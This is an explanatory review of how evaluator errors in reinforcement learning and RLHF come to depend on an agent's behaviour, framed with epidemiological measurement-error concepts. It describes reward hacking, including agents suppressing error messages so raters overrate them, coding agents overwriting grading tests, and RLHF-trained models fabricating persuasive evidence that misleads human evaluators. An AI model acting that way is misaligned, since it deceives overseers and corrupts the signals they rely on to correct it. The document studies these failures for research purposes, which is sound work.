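# Feedback errors that depend on the agent's own actions, and why they resist correction

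## Background: feedback, error rates and differential error

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability, and training changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be a person, a statistical model or a checking program. Every evaluator makes mistakes. Some are unrelated to the agent's behavior, but others depend on it. For example, a grader may approve wrong answers more often when they are long and confident. Epidemiologists face a similar problem, because a medical treatment can change how patients describe their symptoms as well as the symptoms themselves. They have had terms for this problem since the 1950s.

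### How a policy learns from feedback

Most current examples concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For these models, a response is a piece of text or, for an agent that uses tools, the whole sequence of its actions, tool calls and outputs, called a trajectory.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluator during training is a model of human taste. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to one question and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between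 their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model rates them, and an optimiser makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and a reward model fitted to it can carry those faults into every score it gives.

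Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without the reward model. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review across 58 studies. The checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, say, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. For each question the policy produces a group of $G$ responses, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and a common training method compares each response with its group:

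$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one response in four passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the passing response gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update makes the passing response more likely and the others less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, their scores are equal and the question contributes no update. The formula uses only the checker's verdict, so a wrong answer that passes gets the same +1.73 as a right one.

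### Error rates of an evaluator

The true reward $r^*$ is the score the designer intends, and the observed reward $\hat r$ is the score the evaluator gives. The true reward depends on what the designer chooses to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a bad response, and a checker that looks only at the answer will wrongly accept it.

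In the simplest case a response is either good ($r^* = 1$) or bad ($r^* = 0$), and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it. Suppose that somebody who knows the truth goes through 1,000 scored responses, with these invented results:

| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Evaluator rejects | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

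The evaluator accepts 120 of the 600 bad responses, so its false positive rate $\rho_+$ is 20%. It rejects 40 of the 400 good ones, so its false negative rate $\rho_-$ is 10%. Epidemiologists report the rates of correct judgments instead, with sensitivity equal to $1 - \rho_-$ (here 90%) and specificity equal to $1 - \rho_+$ (here 80%).

Predictive values run in the other direction, from the verdict to the truth. Of the 480 accepted responses 360 are good, so the positive predictive value is 75%; of the 520 rejected ones 480 are bad, a negative predictive value of 92%. These figures depend on how common good responses are. Give the same evaluator a harder task, on which only 100 responses in 1,000 are good, and it accepts 90 good ones and 180 bad ones. The positive predictive value falls to 33% although neither error rate has moved. For a share $\pi$ of good responses, sensitivity Se and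 specificity Sp, the general formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{Se}\,\pi}{\text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

The Youden index, $J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$, combines the two error rates into one number, which is 0.7 in the table. A perfect evaluator has $J = 1$. An evaluator that accepts everything never rejects a good response, but its false positive rate is 100%, so $J = 0$ and its verdicts carry no information. If $J$ is negative, the evaluator is more likely to accept a bad response than a good one.

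The index also has a direct meaning as reward. In the table a bad response earns 0.2 on average and a good one 0.9, so a gap of 1 in true reward has become a gap of 0.7. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*$$

provided that the errors depend on nothing except $r^*$. Real evaluators vary widely on this scale. Gupta and Joshi report two measurements on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which makes $J$ about 0.90. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50.

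### Comparing two groups with a faulty measurement

A clinical trial compares groups, so the size of an error in measuring outcomes matters less than whether it is the same in each group. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, calls such an error differential if it is related to the treatment a participant was assigned, and non-differential if it is not. In one of its examples, patients on a new drug have more severe headaches than patients on a placebo, so their doctors order more brain scans and find more symptomless tumours, even though the drug doesn't cause tumours.

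Non-differential error is a milder problem than differential error. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, use a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of control patients truly respond. If we measure both groups with the error rates from the table above, the observed rates are 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 76% and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 48%, so the true difference of 40 points shrinks to 28. The false positive rate adds the same 20 points to both groups and cancels in the subtraction, leaving the true difference multiplied by $J$. The better group therefore still looks better as long as $J$ is positive.

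Epidemiologists call this shrinkage "bias toward the null", and sometimes claim it too readily. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, warn that it does not follow from non-differential error alone. According to Cappelleri and Chambers, it can fail when the outcome has more than two levels. It can also fail when errors in one variable are correlated with errors in another. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, give the example of a single questionnaire that supplies both the exposure and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome and a correctly recorded treatment, the arithmetic above is exact.

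Differential error can even give an estimated effect the wrong sign. In a hypothetical trial, dietitians coach one group to eat less salt and leave a second group alone. Everyone then fills in a questionnaire on whether they stay under a daily limit. The coaching may change both what people eat and what they report. *Assessing Dietary Outcomes in Intervention Studies* (Kirkpatrick, Collins and colleagues, 2018) mentions a desire to appear compliant, which makes reports less accurate, and a greater awareness of what one eats, which makes them more accurate. It cites real trials with evidence of each effect. The next table shows four invented versions of the trial. In all of them, 90% of the people who truly stay under the limit report that they do. The false positive rate is the share of people over the limit who report being under it.

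| Version | Truly under the limit (coached / not) | False positive rate (coached / not) | Reported under the limit (coached / not) | True difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 60% / 40% | 20% / 20% | 62% / 48% | +20 points | +14 points |
| Effect created | 50% / 50% | 50% / 20% | 70% / 55% | 0 | +15 points |
| Effect hidden | 60% / 40% | 15% / 40% | 60% / 60% | +20 points | 0 |
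| Effect reversed | 40% / 50% | 50% / 20% | 66% / 55% | −10 points | +11 points |

In the case where the questionnaire shows a false effect, coaching has changed nobody's diet, but half of the coached people who exceed the salt limit no longer admit it. In the case where it hides a real effect, coaching works but also teaches people to notice the salt in their food, so coached people who are still over the limit report it more accurately than uncoached people do.

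Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, writes the general rule for two versions of an AI agent that the same judge scores, and the algebra carries over to the trial unchanged. Let $D$ be the true difference, $J_0$ the Youden index in the uncoached group and $p_1$ the true rate in the coached group, and let $\Delta$ stand for coached minus uncoached:

$$\text{reported difference} = J_0 D + \Delta\text{Se}\cdot p_1 + \Delta\rho_+\cdot(1 - p_1)$$

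The first term, $J_0 D$, is the true difference between the groups, shrunk by the errors. The other two terms come from the unequal error rates, and they reverse the result when their sum has the opposite sign to $J_0 D$ and is larger in magnitude. In the last version of the trial, the first term is −7 points and the other two sum to +18. When the groups truly differ little, $J_0 D$ is small, and a slight difference in error rates is enough to determine the result.

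Salt intake is really a quantity, and a reward model likewise gives a number instead of a verdict. Keogh, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable*, cover this case by letting reported intake $Q$ follow true intake $T$ along a straight line, with a separate intercept and slope for each group $i$:

$$Q = \alpha_{0i} + \alpha_{1i}T + \text{random error}$$

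Suppose both groups eat 8 grams a day. The uncoached group reports 80% of that, or 6.4 grams, and the coached group reports one gram less, or 5.4 grams. The trial then shows a one-gram reduction even though both groups ate the same amount. Recruiting more people averages out the random error but doesn't remove this one-gram bias.

### Behaviour in the place of treatment

Epidemiologists often use "differential" for a different arrangement. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* defines it as error in an exposure that depends on the outcome. It gives recall bias as an example, because people who have fallen ill may remember past exposures differently from people who have not. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* also defines the term by exposure,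 in cases and non-cases. Keogh and colleagues note that the reverse is true in a diet trial, where the investigators know who received coaching and the error is in the outcome and varies with the treatment.

Feedback on an agent has the same structure as the diet trial. Developers have a record of what the agent did, and the evaluator measures, with error, how well it did. The agent's behaviour corresponds to the treatment, and the error is action-dependent when $\rho_+$ or $\rho_-$ changes with that behaviour. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) write the sensitivity, specificity and Youden index of a judge (a language model that grades other models) as functions $s(x)$, $t(x)$ and $J(x)$, where $x$ describes features of the trajectory such as its length or the number of tool calls. The same judge can therefore have different average error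 rates on two agents that produce different trajectories.

Cochrane notes that differential error is less likely when the people who assess the outcome do not know who had which treatment. This protection, standard in medicine, is of limited use here because a developer can hide an agent's name from a judge but not the behaviour the judge has to score. Li adds that average error rates can differ even if the judge treats both agents identically on every task, because one agent may solve the tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise.

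Errors of this kind have already distorted published comparisons. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models about invented cities, films and scientists and counted how often different follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. The automatic scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Across 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to a reference rater. The rater was itself a language model, and the rates for single prompts are rough because each rests on 48 responses. The seven-point discrepancy between scorer and rater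 is firmer, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8 points. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Li found that one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents by penalising a procedural habit that does not affect the benchmark's own reward.

Training shapes a policy according to its observed reward, so behaviour that fools the measurement can become more common. Treatments are not selected this way. In the salt trial, a random draw decides who receives coaching before anyone answers the questionnaire, so if coaching distorts the answers, it does so as a side effect. The two groups in the trial where the questionnaire created an effect can also represent two styles of answering a question, confident and plain, each right half the time. The evaluator accepts 70% of the confident answers and 55% of the plain ones. Training therefore favours the confident style, solely because the evaluator's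 false positive rate is higher for that style. As the confident style spreads, the overall false positive rate rises from 35% when the policy uses both styles equally to 47% when 90% of answers are confident. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable, meaning that the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. A verdict that flips at random is not exploitable, because no behaviour causes it.

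## How feedback error comes to depend on the agent's behaviour

An evaluator's average error rate can come to depend on the agent's behaviour in four ways. First, and most simply, the policy can start to produce more of the responses that the evaluator misjudges, even if the evaluator itself doesn't change. Second, the agent's actions can hide evidence from the evaluator or tamper with the program that reports the score. Third, human raters may score an action relative to what the agent did before or what they think it can do. Fourth, developers may retrain the evaluator on the agent's output, so that policy and evaluator change together. Several of these can happen in one training run, but correcting the error requires different information for each.

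### Different responses, same evaluator

Take an evaluator that never changes how it treats a given response. Sort the bad responses into kinds, such as confident and plain, and let $e_k$ be the share of bad responses of kind $k$ that the evaluator accepts. Let $w_k(\pi)$ be the share of policy $\pi$'s bad responses that belong to kind $k$. The average false positive rate is then a weighted sum:

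$$\rho_+(\pi) = \sum_k w_k(\pi)\, e_k$$

The false negative rate has the same form, with good responses in place of bad ones and rejections in place of acceptances. When the confident style spread in the earlier example, the weights $w_k$ changed while the values of $e_k$ stayed the same.

An evaluator's false positive rate is averaged over bad responses only, so it can rise even if the policy has not learned to fool the evaluator. Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes, of which 80 contain a visible slip and 20 are coherent but wrong. The evaluator accepts 10% of the mistakes with visible slips and 70% of the coherent ones, or 22 in all, for a false positive rate of 22%. Training then removes 70 of the mistakes with visible slips. The evaluator accepts 15 of the 30 that remain, which is fewer than before, but its false positive rate has more than doubled to 50%.

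*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in real models. Fifteen language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The judges recognised correct solutions fairly reliably whoever wrote them, but they missed more of the mistakes that stronger models made. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Since the Youden index cannot exceed the specificity, it was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's work. This is one comparison among many, but the pattern held across three subject areas and nearly all the judges. Weak models' mistakes were easier to detect because those models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through consistently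 to a wrong solution.

Those were different models rather than successive versions of one policy, so Gupta and Joshi treat the result as indirect evidence about training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tracked a checker's error rates during training. They gave language models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately built faults into the checker, while an exact checker scored the same responses in the background. When the faulty checker flipped verdicts at random, its error rates stayed constant. When it accepted any wrong answer close enough to the right one, its false positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. In the earlier formula, $e_k$ was 1 for near misses and 0 for other mistakes, so the false positive rate was the share of the policy's wrong answers that were near misses, which by about step 50 was nearly all of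 them.

Changes in the policy's behaviour can also reduce feedback error. If a checker wrongly rejects correct answers in a certain format, the policy learns to avoid that format, and the false negative rate falls. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's natural errors, rather than planted ones, change during training. They trained a policy on medical and science questions, using a judge model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models rechecked the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of test questions. Among the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check, the researchers calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.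 With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

That share is one minus a predictive value, so it could rise merely because the policy ran out of real improvements to make. But if error rates are fixed, the formula $\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*$ implies that the average observed reward cannot rise faster than the average true reward. In training with the weak judge, the judge's scores rose sharply while the stronger models' scores improved much less and levelled off. If the stronger models are roughly right, the weak judge's error rates must have changed. Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the wrong credits by type, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, and found that the proportions barely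 changed during training, as one would expect if a fixed evaluator were given more and more of the responses it has always misjudged.

Conditioning on the full response would remove the dependence on the policy. For a fixed evaluator, the probability that it accepts response $y$ to question $x$, written $P(\hat r = 1 \mid x, y)$, is the same whichever policy wrote $y$. A developer who knew this probability and the true reward for every response could calculate the evaluator's error rates on any policy by weighting each response by how often that policy writes it. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of only 20 tokens, so nearly every long response in a checked sample occurs once, and the next policy will write different ones.

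The developer therefore has to group responses, and the dependence comes back inside the groups. The error rate of a group is itself an average over its members:

$$e_k(\pi) = \sum_{y \in k} P_\pi(y \mid k,\, r^*=0)\; P(\hat r = 1 \mid y)$$

Suppose a developer groups answers by length to correct for the evaluator's errors, but a certain opening phrase causes those errors. As the policy uses the phrase more often, the false positive rate among long answers rises, and the correction based on length becomes inaccurate. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer checked cases in each. There are no checked cases for kinds of response that the policy has not yet produced, though training may later favour one of them.

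### Actions that change what the evaluator sees

Sometimes the evaluator judges reasonably from the evidence it has, but the agent's actions determine that evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installs software for a graphics card, and a rater reads the log afterwards. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If an installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried it.

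An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads training. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with an error message −5, and skipping the step 0. A failure with the message hidden is worth −6, because the user has no information about what went wrong. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step, so the rater gives a score of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

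| Agent's choice | What the log shows | True average | Average in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, errors shown | Success or an error message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | Success or nothing | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the step | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Showing errors is actually the best choice, but training on the rater's scores favours hiding them. With these numbers, it does so unless the rater thinks more than five in six silent logs hide a failure. After training, all silent logs do. The rater's 10% is a predictive value, so it depends on how common each case is, which the policy has changed. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew the exact policy would make no such error on average, though they call that case unrealistic.

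To define the error generally, let $G(s)$ be the true total reward of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the total that the rater expects after seeing only the observable part. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

For the hidden failure, $E^+$ is −0.6 − (−6) = 5.4. These terms define two kinds of bad policy, each relative to some reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average $E^+$ and looks better to the rater, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average $E^-$ but a lower true reward, so it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In a second installation example, a successful installation prints nothing to the log. If the rater is too suspicious of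 an empty log, the agent learns to print a long, detailed one that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not the one that looks best, at least one of these failures must occur. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations. The argument is short. Write a bar for the average under a policy. For any policy,

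$$\bar G_{\text{obs}} - \bar G = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $\bar G_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $\bar G$ than the truly optimal policy, so its $\bar G_{\text{obs}} - \bar G$ is larger. Because this difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, the policy must also have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$. In the first case it shows deceptive inflation, and in the second overjustification.

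A more attentive rater would not help here, because two runs that leave identical logs must receive the same score. Even knowing exactly what the rater believes does not always let the designer correct the error. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. Lang and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF and a learning algorithm given the rater's exact beliefs in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the other algorithm found it in three settings, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

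An agent can also act on the channel that carries the score. A coding agent may work in the same file system as the tests that grade it, and can overwrite them so that any program passes. Good and bad programs then receive the same reward, so the Youden index on such runs is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Theorists model such cases as a corrupted reward channel.

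### Human error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people wrongly approved a model's answers before and after it was trained with RLHF. The experiment used small language models and two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with access to the story and three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. None of the evaluators knew which version of the model they were judging.

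| Task | Reward during training | Human false positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model fitted to human judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, which rules out the explanation that the trained model made its mistakes on questions that are harder to judge. On the two-option questions, both versions must have picked the same wrong answer, so only the argument for it differed. Both versions invented evidence, but people found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments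 contained fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote for themselves. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's output, so carelessness does not explain the result.

A later re-examination by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on what caused the rise. They found that the training code for the question task cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The researchers reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned step by step and giving the full story to both the policy and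 the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They wrote that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in training software. The dispute is therefore about how typical the setup was. The human error rates are a sound measure of how people judged those particular outputs, but they are weak evidence that RLHF would have the same effect where the reward model can check the answer. The question task looks most like the hidden-evidence problem of the installation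 logs, because a reward model without the story could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The resulting arguments then fooled people who did have the story.

Other work has found that misleading language increases under RLHF, but has not measured how often it deceives anyone. In *Machine Bullshit (2025)*, training raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%. It also increased four habits on the Marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

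### Scores relative to past behaviour or supposed ability

Human trainers do not always give the same action the same score, even when they see everything. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as an agent learns, but this could have been because the trainers were getting tired rather than because the agent's behaviour had changed. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, rating every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

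The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour in advance. Some participants heard that their dog was "bad" at the task and watched it walk straight through the green squares in two rounds. Others had an "alright" dog, which avoided the green squares but took a detour, or a "good" one, which took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants gave its first step average feedback of +9.8 after bad rounds, −18.3 after alright rounds and −10.8 after good ones. Only the bad group differed reliably from the other two. Because participants had both seen the earlier rounds and heard the dog described, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

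MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as an advantage, which compares an action with what the agent would usually do:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following $\pi$ throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 if it nearly always takes the best. The dog experiment only partly fits this account, because an alright dog that repeated its behaviour received the lowest average score even though its advantage was zero.

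Feedback of this kind is an error only if the training method treats it as a fixed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that treats each score as an advantage, and used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours. Pooling scores from different stages of training causes problems. In the example with three actions, the middle action gets +1 early on, while the best action gets about 0 once the agent takes it every time. A reward model fitted to both scores would rank the middle action above the best one. Access to the full response does not fix this, because the score also depends on the history the rater has seen.

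The finding is still cited, though little new evidence supports it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* lists it as "model dependency" among the properties of human feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* still bases the point on the 2017 study and does not extend it to other kinds of signal.

RLHF usually asks raters for comparisons instead of scores, which removes part of the problem. If a rater compares two actions in the same situation, $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for both and cancels. But $Q^\pi$ still depends on what the agent will do next, so raters need some idea of the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road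 is better for a perfect driver and worse for one that makes mistakes. A rater who wrongly expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive over the edge.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares, where the agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. When half the moves were random, training gave an average return of −7.36 if the simulated rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed the agent was flawless. For a flawless agent, the average return was 7.92 if the rater knew it was flawless and 3.47 if the rater believed half its moves were random. The correct belief usually gave the best result, but with 10% random moves, training worked better when the rater assumed no mistakes than when the rater knew the truth.

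To test whether people's preferences respond to such beliefs, they showed participants a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then chose between pairs of clips, one faster and one more cautious, all showing legal driving. People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This is the chance that a random person who saw the crashes leans more towards caution than a random person who saw good driving, minus the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The evidence is modest, since the analysis kept 138 of 259 participants and used only answers given with extreme confidence, but it suggests that a rater's preferences between the same two clips can change because of something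 else the agent did earlier.

### Evaluators retrained on the agent's output

Developers have a good reason to update an evaluator during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, that lost accuracy as the policy changed. Retraining on recent responses can repair such a model, provided that the new labels come from a reliable outside source. It also means that both parts of the weighted sum now change with the training step $t$:

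$$\rho_+(t) = \sum_k w_k(\pi_t)\, e_k(\phi_t)$$

Here $\phi_t$ stands for the evaluator's current settings, which depend on what earlier policies produced. An error rate measured at one step may be out of date a few hundred steps later, because both the responses and the evaluator may have changed.

Without outside labels, the evaluator can pick up the policy's mistakes. The extreme case is majority-vote training, which has no separate evaluator. The policy answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. Suppose the right answer is 15. Early in training, ten attempts might give 12 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The key is wrong, but only two of the ten rewards are, because the other eight answers are also wrong and get no reward. Training makes 12 more likely. Later, nine attempts give 12 and one gives 15, so all ten rewards are wrong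 and the Youden index for that question is −1.

Measurements show both stages. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. In a longer run from another study, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising.

Freezing the evaluator does not solve this. In one experiment that rewarded the policy for confidence in its own answers, the policy began to exploit a frozen copy of the scorer near step 100, while a run whose scorer changed along with the policy showed no such exploitation over all 150 steps. In other studies with longer runs, training on the policy's own confidence also collapsed.

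## What training does with random and with action-dependent errors

### Errors that depend only on the truth

Suppose the evaluator's error rates are the same for every kind of response. The expected score of a response $y$ then depends only on whether it is good or bad, and equals $\rho_+ + J\,r^*(y)$. Over everything the policy writes, the average observed reward is $\rho_+ + J\,\bar r^*$, where $\bar r^*$ is the average true reward. Training compares each response with its group, and the subtraction gives

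$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid y] - (\rho_+ + J\,\bar r^*) = J\,\bigl(r^*(y) - \bar r^*\bigr)$$

The false positive rate cancels, as it did between the two groups of the clinical trial, leaving the correct learning signal multiplied by $J$. Take the evaluator from the first table, with $\rho_+ = 0.2$ and $J = 0.7$, and a policy that is right 40% of the time. The average observed reward is 0.48, so on average a good response scores 0.42 above this and a bad one 0.28 below. With a perfect evaluator, the differences would be 0.60 and 0.40. The policy therefore moves in the right direction, but in smaller steps. Many individual verdicts are wrong, but the errors average out over enough responses.

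The common training method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which adds a further factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences with a mean-field approximation, which replaces the random sample of responses with its average. In the simplest version, the share $g$ of good responses changes over time as

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,g^2(1-g)^2$$

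where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. Every factor except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, the share of good responses rises towards 100%. At zero it stays where it is, and below zero it falls until only bad responses are left. The size of $J$ affects only the speed: at $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

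To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, and flipped the verdicts of the tests at chosen rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. These are the results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
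| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

False positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Going by the formula, this may be because false positives make $\sigma$ larger on problems the policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a problem one time in eight, an evaluator that rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones rewards fewer than 4% of responses, and $\sigma$ is 0.19. An evaluator that accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones rewards 74%, and $\sigma$ is 0.44. The ratio $J/\sigma$ is 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so learning starts more than twice as fast when the errors are false negatives.

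### Limits of the tolerance

None of the noisy runs in the table reached 20.8%. The theory predicts that the runs with $J$ above zero would eventually catch up, but developers train on a fixed budget, so slower learning usually produces a worse model.

Longer training may not help either. Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower $J$ weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to where it started and stays there. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have occurred because the study left out a common limit on the size of each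 update. Restoring the limit in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

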